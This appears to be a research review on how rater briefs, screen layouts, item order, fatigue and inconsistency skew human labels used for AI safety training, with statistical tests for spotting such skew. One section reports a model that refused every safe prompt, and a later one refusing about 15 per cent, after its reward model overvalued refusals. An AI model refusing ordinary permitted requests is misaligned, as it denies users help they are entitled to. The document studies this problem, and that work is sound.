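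Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage on test labels from the layout they had trained on. Such an advantage would be expected if each layout had given raters a different idea of hate speech. The scores depended more on which layout had produced the test labels. This was clearest on another measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random tweet with the label higher than a random tweet without it. On the combined test labels, the hate speech classifiers all scored between 0.794 and 0.806 by this measure.

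The layouts may therefore have changed how readily and carefully raters used a label more than which tweets they thought were worst. Such a shift hardly matters to a developer who only wants to rank messages, but it matters to one who removes every message above a fixed score. It also makes evaluation less reliable, because the same classifier can look better or worse depending on the screen layout used to collect the test labels.

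### Order and tiredness

Raters who went through their tweets twice saw up to 100 screens, and Kern and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue made their labels worse on the second pass. Two results fit this explanation. Classifiers for offensive language did worse on test labels from raters who had labeled hate speech first than on test labels from raters who had started with offensive language. The hate speech classifier trained on second-pass labels also needed more data than the others to reach an acceptable score.

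The researchers did not test for fatigue, however. Raters on their second pass were more tired, but they had also seen every tweet before and had just spent half the session thinking about a different label.

A rater who speeds up may have learned the task or may have stopped reading carefully, and speed alone doesn't show which. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time people needed per tweet dropped early in a session, and the researchers judged that this early phase lasted about 25 tweets. They compared those tweets with the next 25 and left out the rest, partly because the data contained possible signs of fatigue.

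A label can also depend on the item just before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found this in three crowdsourced datasets (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). After using one label, a rater may be more or less likely to use it again, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues likewise found that people's judgments change with the order of the items (*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*).

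Order effects distort labels most when every rater sees the items in the same order. If a mildly rude reply always follows a death threat, it may look harmless by comparison to every rater, and hiring more raters won't help. If each rater gets a different random order, the reply will follow a death threat for some and a recipe for others, and much of the effect will cancel out.

### Changing the question in preference tasks

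The experiments so far concern single labels, but much safety training relies on preference pairs. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting such preferences is partly survey research, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers, and partly content moderation, because the answers determine what a model may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in defining which population the raters represent and ensuring that questions measure what they should. They base this on the general literature and a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017.

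The comparison with surveys has limits. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) points out that a survey questions a sample of people to estimate something about a population. A developer usually wants to learn about the responses being rated. But both depend on people interpreting questions as intended, and there is little research on how small changes to a preference interface affect their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book about the method, calls designing the interface "more of an art than a science".

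Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose without changing what they want. Participants watched a delivery vehicle take two short paths across a grid and chose between the paths, rather than judging chatbot responses. Most moves lost a point or two, a coin earned one, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers taught everyone these values and could therefore calculate which path a person following a given rule would choose.

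They tested two main rules for how raters choose between paths. The points rule favours the path that collects more points. The regret rule favours the path with better decisions, meaning moves that give away fewer points compared with the best possible move. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can win on points and lose on regret. Both rules use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of each choice, with a path's score being its points under the first rule and minus its total regret under the second. A developer who assumes one rule while raters follow the other will misread their choices.

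In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one of the rules. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended rule.

| Change to the task | People per group | Points rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teaching people the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
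| Teaching the rule, then switching to another game | 10 | Significant | No effect |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and made choices that fit the points rule more closely. The question for the regret rule, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", had little effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose that way, as the same researchers had found in earlier work.

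A new question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up. The question did not significantly increase the influence of the expected outcome, but it moved choices towards the regret rule.

Teaching people a rule worked better than rewording the question, but it took about twice as long and seems to have tired them. Those who had learned the regret rule and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than those who had learned the simpler points rule. This suggests that long training on a complicated safety policy may not carry over well to new kinds of request.

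The groups were very small, and the significance tests compared individual choices, about 50 from each person, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence. The researchers also replaced many people who failed comprehension or attention tests (33 of 60 in the question experiment and 19 of 49 in the first training experiment). In the latter, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 who had learned the regret rule, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

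After training in the points rule, people followed it closely, but reward functions learned from their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule. Changing the question altered people's choices only slightly, but it led to better reward functions for both rules in the ordinary game.

The two rules make no difference for a single chatbot response, because there is no sequence of moves to judge, but they could matter for whole conversations. A reply that immediately calms an upset user may do less to move them towards getting help than one that asks a difficult question, and the wording of the task may decide which reply a rater prefers.

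Raters may also have their own aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool in which people changed their decisions when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they considered desirable. Instructions that mention the purpose of the work may therefore change the labels raters give.

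### Raters who contradict themselves

If people work out many of their preferences only when someone asks, the same rater should sometimes answer the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of PRISM pairs and 35.7 per cent of PluriHarms pairs.

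One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

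The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had scored an identical exchange very differently. They concluded that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting, and that in another 14 the person could have applied several reasonable standards. For example, one person was shown a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers based these conclusions on their own reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons.

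In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore made the data stricter, and it flipped almost a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm. Background, political views and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

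Some of this may come from the way the researchers measured consistency. A person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so they will look both strict and consistent. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. A consistent rater can still be wrong, since they can misunderstand the question the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering by consistency would improve reward models.

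Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that raters often don't notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. The explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one 200 times, and people missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the other response as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

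This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on whether they meant them. It doesn't mean that 91 per cent of the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so people had to remember the other, and some of their explanations still fitted the response they had originally chosen.

Inconsistent ratings can still contain useful information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people in PRISM said they valued with what they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched the overall pattern of qualities they saw in the responses, and people who had asked for a certain length tended to reward it. Raters differed from one another in stable ways, but each gave so few ratings that estimates of any one person's preferences were hard to reproduce. PRISM may therefore be more reliable for studying broad patterns than individual people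 or single items.

### When errors average out

Errors caused by question wording, order and rater fatigue would average out over thousands of labels if they were independent of each other and equally likely to go in either direction. A rater who sometimes presses the wrong button by accident makes errors of this kind, and they do little harm in a large dataset.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when averaging labels fails to correct for raters whose judgment changes under stress or after long exposure to distressing material. If some of these states are common and shift choices in the same direction, the reward model learns from a mixture of preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of rested raters prefer a cautious response to a more direct one, but 80 per cent of exhausted raters do. If each group supplies half the labels, the cautious response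 wins 70 per cent of the time. The reward model will then score it about 0.85 higher than the direct response, instead of 0.41 higher with rested raters alone. More labels from the same mixture will make the 0.85 estimate more precise but won't move it towards 0.41.

Errors that raters share also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n labels for an item are worth only

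n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand labels are worth about twenty.

A shift shared by raters changes their choices between two responses only if it changes how they see one relative to the other, for example because tired people prefer shorter answers. If exhausted raters find both responses more harmful by the same small amount, their choices stay the same. Single harm labels would still change, because a rater who becomes stricter marks more items as harmful.

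Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study that would look for traces of rater stress in the style of existing models, but they report no data. They note that most public evidence about psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much less from preference ranking. Nobody has yet shown that tired or distressed raters shifted a language model's behaviour in a particular direction.

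The evidence for directional effects is much stronger for the layout of a task. Each layout in the experiment by Kern and colleagues produced about 9,000 labels of each kind. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent across layouts, a wider spread than would be expected if layout only added random errors that balance out. Ten times as many raters using the single screen would have made the estimate for that layout more precise, but would not have moved it towards the result of another layout.

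The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data after flipping some of the labels. Random flips halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses once about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for a small model, and about 33 per cent for a larger one. Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps almost eliminated the average gap in both models, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less damage.

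Close pairs are probably also the ones that wording, order and tiredness affect most, since a rater with a strong preference is harder to sway. The usual check, a model's accuracy at predicting choices, might not reveal the problem. When Wu flipped 10 per cent of labels at random, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Because these errors were artificial, the experiment can show how much harm they would do, but not how often raters make them.

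## Whether raters apply written rules or their own judgment

Kern and colleagues gave all their raters the same definitions, but changing the layout alone still changed the labels. A developer writing a brief must also make a more basic choice between asking raters for their own view and having them apply the developer's rules. Many developers make this choice without noticing. If the brief contains only the question "Is this response harmful?", raters don't know whose idea of harm to use. Anthropic's red-team workers had to decide this for themselves.

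### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a single belief that the dataset's makers have set out in guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

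Röttger and colleagues don't consider either written rules or raters' own judgment better in general. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels then neither show the range of opinion nor follow one standard. They sorted 11 English datasets of abusive language by this distinction and could not clearly place two. Raters for one of these had 11 criteria for hate speech, but some depended on the rater's opinion, such as whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag.

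To compare the options, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what others might think | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines; ignore personal feelings | 93.7 | 0.78 |
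| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but people who had only a short definition agreed no more than people giving their own opinion. These last two groups also did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. This may help explain why agreement was low for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, even though Meta had defined offensive language for its workers.

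The detailed rules may not explain the whole gap between the groups, because only the group that had them was also told to set personal feelings aside while applying the criteria. The researchers also chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary tweets, many of which are clear cases. Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since twenty people can all apply a bad rule in the same way.

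### Judging facts and judging violations

A developer with a written rule can ask raters directly whether a text breaks it, or ask whether the text has the features the rule forbids and use software to determine whether it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same one.

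The researchers invented rules for four settings. An item broke the rule if it had any of three features.

| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations when people judged features (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
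| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender, etc.; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |

Each of the four settings had 2,000 photos or comments. For each item, twenty people said which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person chose at least one. Another twenty read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. In all four settings, the researchers counted more violations from the people who judged only features than from those who read the rule.

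A person who considers three features has three chances to say yes by mistake, which could inflate the number of violations. These extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because people who judged features also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people who judged violations did.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. They told a third group of people the purpose of the features, for example that meals should be healthy and wholesome, but this group's answers still differed from direct judgments about the rule. For forum comments, this context even raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4 to 10 per cent. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, had no significant effect, and neither did asking about the features first.

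The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistaken finding of guilt may harm someone, while a mistake about a feature only misdescribes the world. The results for disputed items, where at least a fifth of the people judging features disagreed with the rest, fit this explanation. Among disputed meals, 63 per cent received significantly different verdicts under the two methods, compared with 38 per cent of all meals.

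Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. Classifiers trained on feature judgments were less accurate and more often found violations where people had found none. On average, their accuracy fell by as much as it did from adding 20 to 40 per cent random errors to the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, training a small language model on direct judgments instead of feature judgments improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature judgments improved accuracy by only 2.1 per cent.

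These tests rest on the assumption that direct judgments are the right standard. A developer who thinks people are too lenient about violations could take the same results as a reason to use feature judgments. The researchers leave open which method is correct. They also selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, which makes disagreement more likely than in a random sample.

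The difference was fairly small for the forum comments, which are the closest to safety data. It still matters for briefs with a checklist of harms, like the one for BeaverTails. If safety raters behave like these crowdworkers, they will label responses more strictly when they check for each harm in turn than when they judge whether a response breaks the policy. Even detailed guidelines like those Röttger and colleagues used don't rule this out, because their raters decided whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech, not whether a platform should remove it.

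### Gaps in OpenAI's instructions

OpenAI has reported several cases in which its instructions to raters had unwanted results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked responses. They had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

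The contractors had clear rules at each stage, but the rules set different priorities. When they produced training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, a standard the model had not been trained to meet. The researchers knew about this mismatch. They cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training the model to refuse requests would have required difficult decisions that they left for later. The resulting model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

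Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the response contained violent content, insulted a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. This made the task easier, but most of the new questions concern features of the text rather than its likely consequences.

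An instruction can also have too strong an effect. InstructGPT sometimes said that a simple question had no single answer when it did have one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to contractors to reward "epistemic humility" (openness about the limits of one's knowledge). Contractors may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly. The researchers did not test this by removing the instruction.

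OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that under-specified instructions to raters can make a model both too permissive and too cautious. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview of how to make a bomb. In another early response, the model refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, saying it was not supposed to help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI doesn't trace either example to a particular gap in the instructions, so its explanation is its own diagnosis rather than an experimental result.

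Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when some raters for OpenAI ranked responses to people who mentioned self-harm, they favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers blame such problems on instructions that leave raters to rely on their own biases.

OpenAI had a more serious problem with raters who knew its policies well and had labelled similar prompts for months. For each prompt, the raters collected four responses and scored them from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and a response with forbidden content scored 1. OpenAI asked for diverse responses but didn't say how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among the four.

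Only a third of the safe prompts were paired with a refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The first language model trained with it refused every safe prompt in the researchers' test set, even though safety data made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. This could have happened even if the raters had scored every response correctly, because the missing rule was about which responses to collect.

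To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about fifty. They then trained a second model, which no longer refused everything. In a test with human evaluators, it gave no unsafe responses but still refused about 15 per cent of safe prompts, compared with 2 per cent for a model trained without safety data.

This is the best evidence among OpenAI's examples, because fixing the suspected fault changed the model's behaviour. It doesn't prove that an extra sentence in the instructions would have prevented the problem, since the researchers edited the data instead of collecting it again. OpenAI's wider response was to have language models apply written rules during training.

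### Guidelines known from leaks

Outsiders often learn about companies' current rater guidelines only through leaks. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, written for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Two weeks later, 404 Media described documents for contractors who rate Microsoft Copilot's image edits. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) summarises the criteria.

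A contractor sees a user's request to Copilot, the original picture and two edited versions, and picks the better edit. The criteria are whether the edit follows the instructions, whether it preserves what should stay the same, whether it has visible flaws, and how good it is overall. They don't cover whether Copilot should have made the edit. One contractor told 404 Media that many requests were sexual and "dubiously consensual", and another mentioned requests to shorten a woman's skirt.

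If both edits do what the user asked, a contractor who applies only these criteria has to prefer the more convincing one. Microsoft may have separate rules for reporting requests for non-consensual images, or may keep those ratings out of training. If it does neither, contractors who follow the guidelines could teach the model to make such images more convincing.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne asks why developers should pay attention to raters' answers at all. One reason is that developers can't judge every response themselves. If that is the reason, raters extend the developers' judgment to new cases, and the developers can overrule them whenever they disagree.

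Raters can also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Designers who disagree with that evidence have a reason to reconsider. Finally, raters can have authority, meaning a right to help decide how a model behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares raters in this role to a "mini-legislature". If raters had this authority, designers would have a reason to follow their decision even while still thinking it was wrong.

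Each role calls for a different brief and a different way of handling the answers:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | What fits the company's policy | Compare with the designers' own answers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the response is true, given what they know | Look for agreement among raters | Majority verdict |
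| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What most people would think | Don't expect agreement | Keep the share of each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | What the model should be allowed to do | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply written rules, fits the extension role, where raters apply the developer's judgment on its behalf. Descriptive labelling, in which raters use their own judgment, suits raters who provide evidence about a community's views, and sometimes those who have the authority to decide the question themselves. Neither fits very well when raters provide evidence about facts. A developer who asks a pharmacist whether a dose is safe wants the right answer, rather than the pharmacist's personal feeling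 or the company's opinion.

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under the extension role. Its researchers said they were training the model to match their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them on at least 75 per cent of test items. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data fits the evidence role better, because the company relied on its workers' own judgment. Coyne's main example of the authority role is jury learning, a method in which selected groups of people determine a classifier's verdict, though the developer still decides which groups to include and in what proportions.

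Mixing incompatible roles in one project causes problems. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive but dismisses raters who disagree with the staff, the data will represent neither group properly. Vague instructions can also lead raters to adopt different roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could judge harmlessness by OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters often disagree. The low agreement among people given only a short definition of hate speech is consistent with that explanation.

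Coyne also warns about companies that present raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping control themselves. If the model then causes harm, the raters seem partly responsible, although the company made the important decisions. The extension role avoids this because responsibility clearly stays with the developer, but it lets a few designers decide how a model treats all its users.

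The right role for raters depends on the question. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers, ask a community whether quoting offensive song lyrics is acceptable, and let representatives of the public decide how a model should handle political controversies. "Harmless" covers several of these questions, so Coyne recommends splitting it and collecting each kind of judgment separately. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the judgments when they conflict.

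This is a philosophical argument, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach their task. Balagopalan and colleagues' findings suggest that the choice of role would change the labels. People might be more lenient when deciding whether a model should be allowed to say something than when deciding whether the statement is offensive, but none of these researchers tested that with chatbot responses.

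### What rules and open questions are good for

Detailed rules are better for a developer who wants a model to treat similar requests alike. They also make disagreement useful, because it means a rater has misread the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues reviewed samples of raters' work weekly to find such gaps, and eventually had to explain with examples what they meant by "diverse" responses.

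Written rules also let people see what a developer counts as harmful and object to it, but only if the developer publishes them. Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators became public in 2021 through a whistleblower. A company may have to write rules as long as these, and Röttger and colleagues point out that even very detailed guidelines leave some cases to raters' own judgment.

Open questions are better for finding out where people disagree and why. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which raters who were not Black were more likely to label African American English as toxic. In another study, people in eight countries disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language was, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A single rule for both would hide how much more people disagree about sexually explicit language.

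Open questions can also reveal harms that the rules leave out. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler for bias, sexual content and violence. Participants also wrote 5,372 optional comments, which recorded reactions that the fixed categories alone would have missed. Some people found distorted faces frightening, or were upset by red paint that looked like blood. Fear came up 233 times, most often about violent images and next most often about images that people had not considered harmful.

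The participants also rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so even a request for a personal opinion should specify whose harm it concerns. The comments are limited evidence, because participants left them for only about 17 per cent of ratings and a third wrote none. Some reactions may also have little to do with safety. A distorted face could just be a badly made picture, and a developer still needs a rule to decide whether a model should avoid it.

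Asking raters for their own judgment preserves disagreement only if enough people rate each item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative range of opinions requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One study they cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Ouyang and colleagues used a single rater for most of InstructGPT's comparisons to keep costs down. With only one answer, a developer can't tell a misapplied rule from a minority opinion, and the reward model learns from both in the same way.

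## How to detect skew that came from the instructions

Most people who use a safety dataset have only its texts and labels, not the instructions or any record of who did the work. They can still look for suspicious patterns, some of which strongly suggest that the instructions are the cause. But to show that instructions caused a pattern, someone has to give different instructions to randomly chosen groups of workers.

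### Why reward models pick up stock phrases

Suppose raters compare pairs of responses to red-team prompts, and some responses contain a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that". The simplest possible reward model checks only for this phrase. It scores responses with the phrase at w and all others at zero. If both responses in a pair contain the phrase, or neither does, their scores are equal and the pair has no effect on w. If only one does, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

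P(raters prefer the response with the phrase) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

If raters preferred the phrase in k of n such pairs, the logarithm of the probability of all their choices is

k × ln(P) + (n − k) × ln(1 − P)

This is highest when P equals k/n, so w = ln(P / (1 − P)). If the phrase won 80 per cent of the time, its weight is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

This calculation doesn't include the prompt, so the phrase adds 1.39 points even to a reply to a question about growing tomatoes, and a helpful answer without it has to make up the difference with other features. A real reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that refusals are good only after harmful requests, but it needs examples in which refusals lose. If the developer adds 250 pairs with harmless prompts, in which the phrase wins 20 per cent of the time, to 1,000 red-team pairs, the phrase wins 850 of 1,250 comparisons and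 its weight in the simple model falls to 0.75. OpenAI's reward model, which scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, had been trained on too few pairs of this kind.

Reinforcement learning can turn such a preference into a habit. Training to the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of a response with the phrase, compared with an otherwise equal response without it, by exp(w/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a weight w of 1.39, the odds rise by a factor of 4 if β is 1, 16 if β is 0.5, and about a million if β is 0.1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

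*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. Raters chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. On their own, these shares would give weights of about 0.64 and 0.18.

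The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing jargon. They disagreed on only about 15 per cent of the pairs testing structure, even though the training data was much more lopsided on that feature, because people liked the structured answers too. The size of an imbalance in the data therefore does not reliably predict how badly a model will misjudge that feature. The test used only 100 pairs per feature, and the rewriting may have changed other things.

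### Testing single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple test for annotation artifacts. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself. The test measures how far a word departs from this ideal:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share if the word made no difference. Suppose a word appears in 400 prompts and raters labelled 75 per cent of them harmful, while half of all prompts in the dataset are harmful. The difference between p and p₀ is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.025, so z is 10.

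A dataset contains thousands of words, and some will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, the dataset of sentences about photo captions. At a significance level of 1 per cent, around 280 harmless words would have failed the test. They therefore divided the 1 per cent by the number of words, a method known as the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. With the same threshold and a base rate of 50 per cent, a word would fail the test at these shares:

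| Prompts containing the word | Share labelled harmful at which the word fails (%) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 99.6 |
| 100 | 74.8 |
| 400 | 62.4 |
| 10,000 | 52.5 |

A ranking by pointwise mutual information, as in the original work on SNLI, depends only on the share of a word's uses that have a given label, so it puts rare, extreme words like "nobody" at the top. The z-test also finds common words with a slight skew. Its two strongest results for neutral sentences in SNLI were "for" and "to", which can both introduce a purpose. Workers often added a purpose to make a sentence neutral, and the sample sentence in their guidelines also had one.

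Slight skews can still affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-scoring words than on the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in ordinary sentences may be different.

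The same paper models how a writer's bias produces such a skew. In the model, a writer thinks of texts without any bias but discards a share r of those in which a given word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then has the "right" label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining texts that contain it. In the example above, 75 per cent of those texts had the "right" label, which would mean that the writer discarded two-thirds of the texts with the "wrong" one. A larger dataset made the same way will have the same skew, and more words will fail the test.

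Hiring more writers doesn't help with habits that all the writers share. Gardner and colleagues name instructions given to everyone as one source of such habits. Other sources are widespread beliefs and ordinary word frequency, and the z-test can't tell these sources apart.

Safety data also needs a different standard from NLI. "Bomb" really is more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones, so we should expect it to fail the test even in a carefully made dataset. Failures are more worrying for words with no obvious link to harm and for names of social groups. The results also depend on the expected share, p₀. Researchers who checked *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of common-sense knowledge, set p₀ to each label's actual share of the data and ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times. Of 3,852 words, 83 failed.

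The formula also treats every text as independent, which is a poor assumption if a few workers wrote most of them. Suppose ten workers each wrote 40 of the 400 prompts above, and the labels of prompts by the same worker have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 4.9 times as large, and z falls from 10 to about 4.5, below the threshold in the table. This correction requires worker numbers that show who wrote each prompt.

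### Hiding part of the input

Classifiers can label many natural language inference (NLI) sentences without the premise, and similar tests exist for safety data. A developer can train a classifier on prompts alone to predict which ones have a refusal as the training answer. If the first few words of the prompt are enough, the data is probably skewed. In preference pairs, both responses share the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't be used to predict which one was preferred. The useful test is whether a classifier can predict this from the responses alone.

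The responses alone are often enough to predict how people or reward models will judge them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, predicted people's choices from numerical representations of the two responses, and adding the prompt did not improve the predictions. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the problem from reasoning tasks hardly changed the scores of leading reward models. Changing the numbers in a solution or disrupting its reasoning affected the scores much more.

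Training a reward model may not require whole responses. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on responses cut to 50 or 40 per cent of their length did about as well on a standard benchmark as models trained on full responses. Cutting the responses to 33 or 25 per cent lowered performance only slightly. This held for all three datasets in the experiment.

Such results also have innocent explanations. Movva and colleagues point out that a response often reveals the prompt, for example by starting with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". A refusal is usually obvious from its first sentence, and if raters cared mainly about whether the model refused, they didn't need to read the rest. A low score doesn't prove that the data is clean, because it rules out only the patterns that the classifier could learn.

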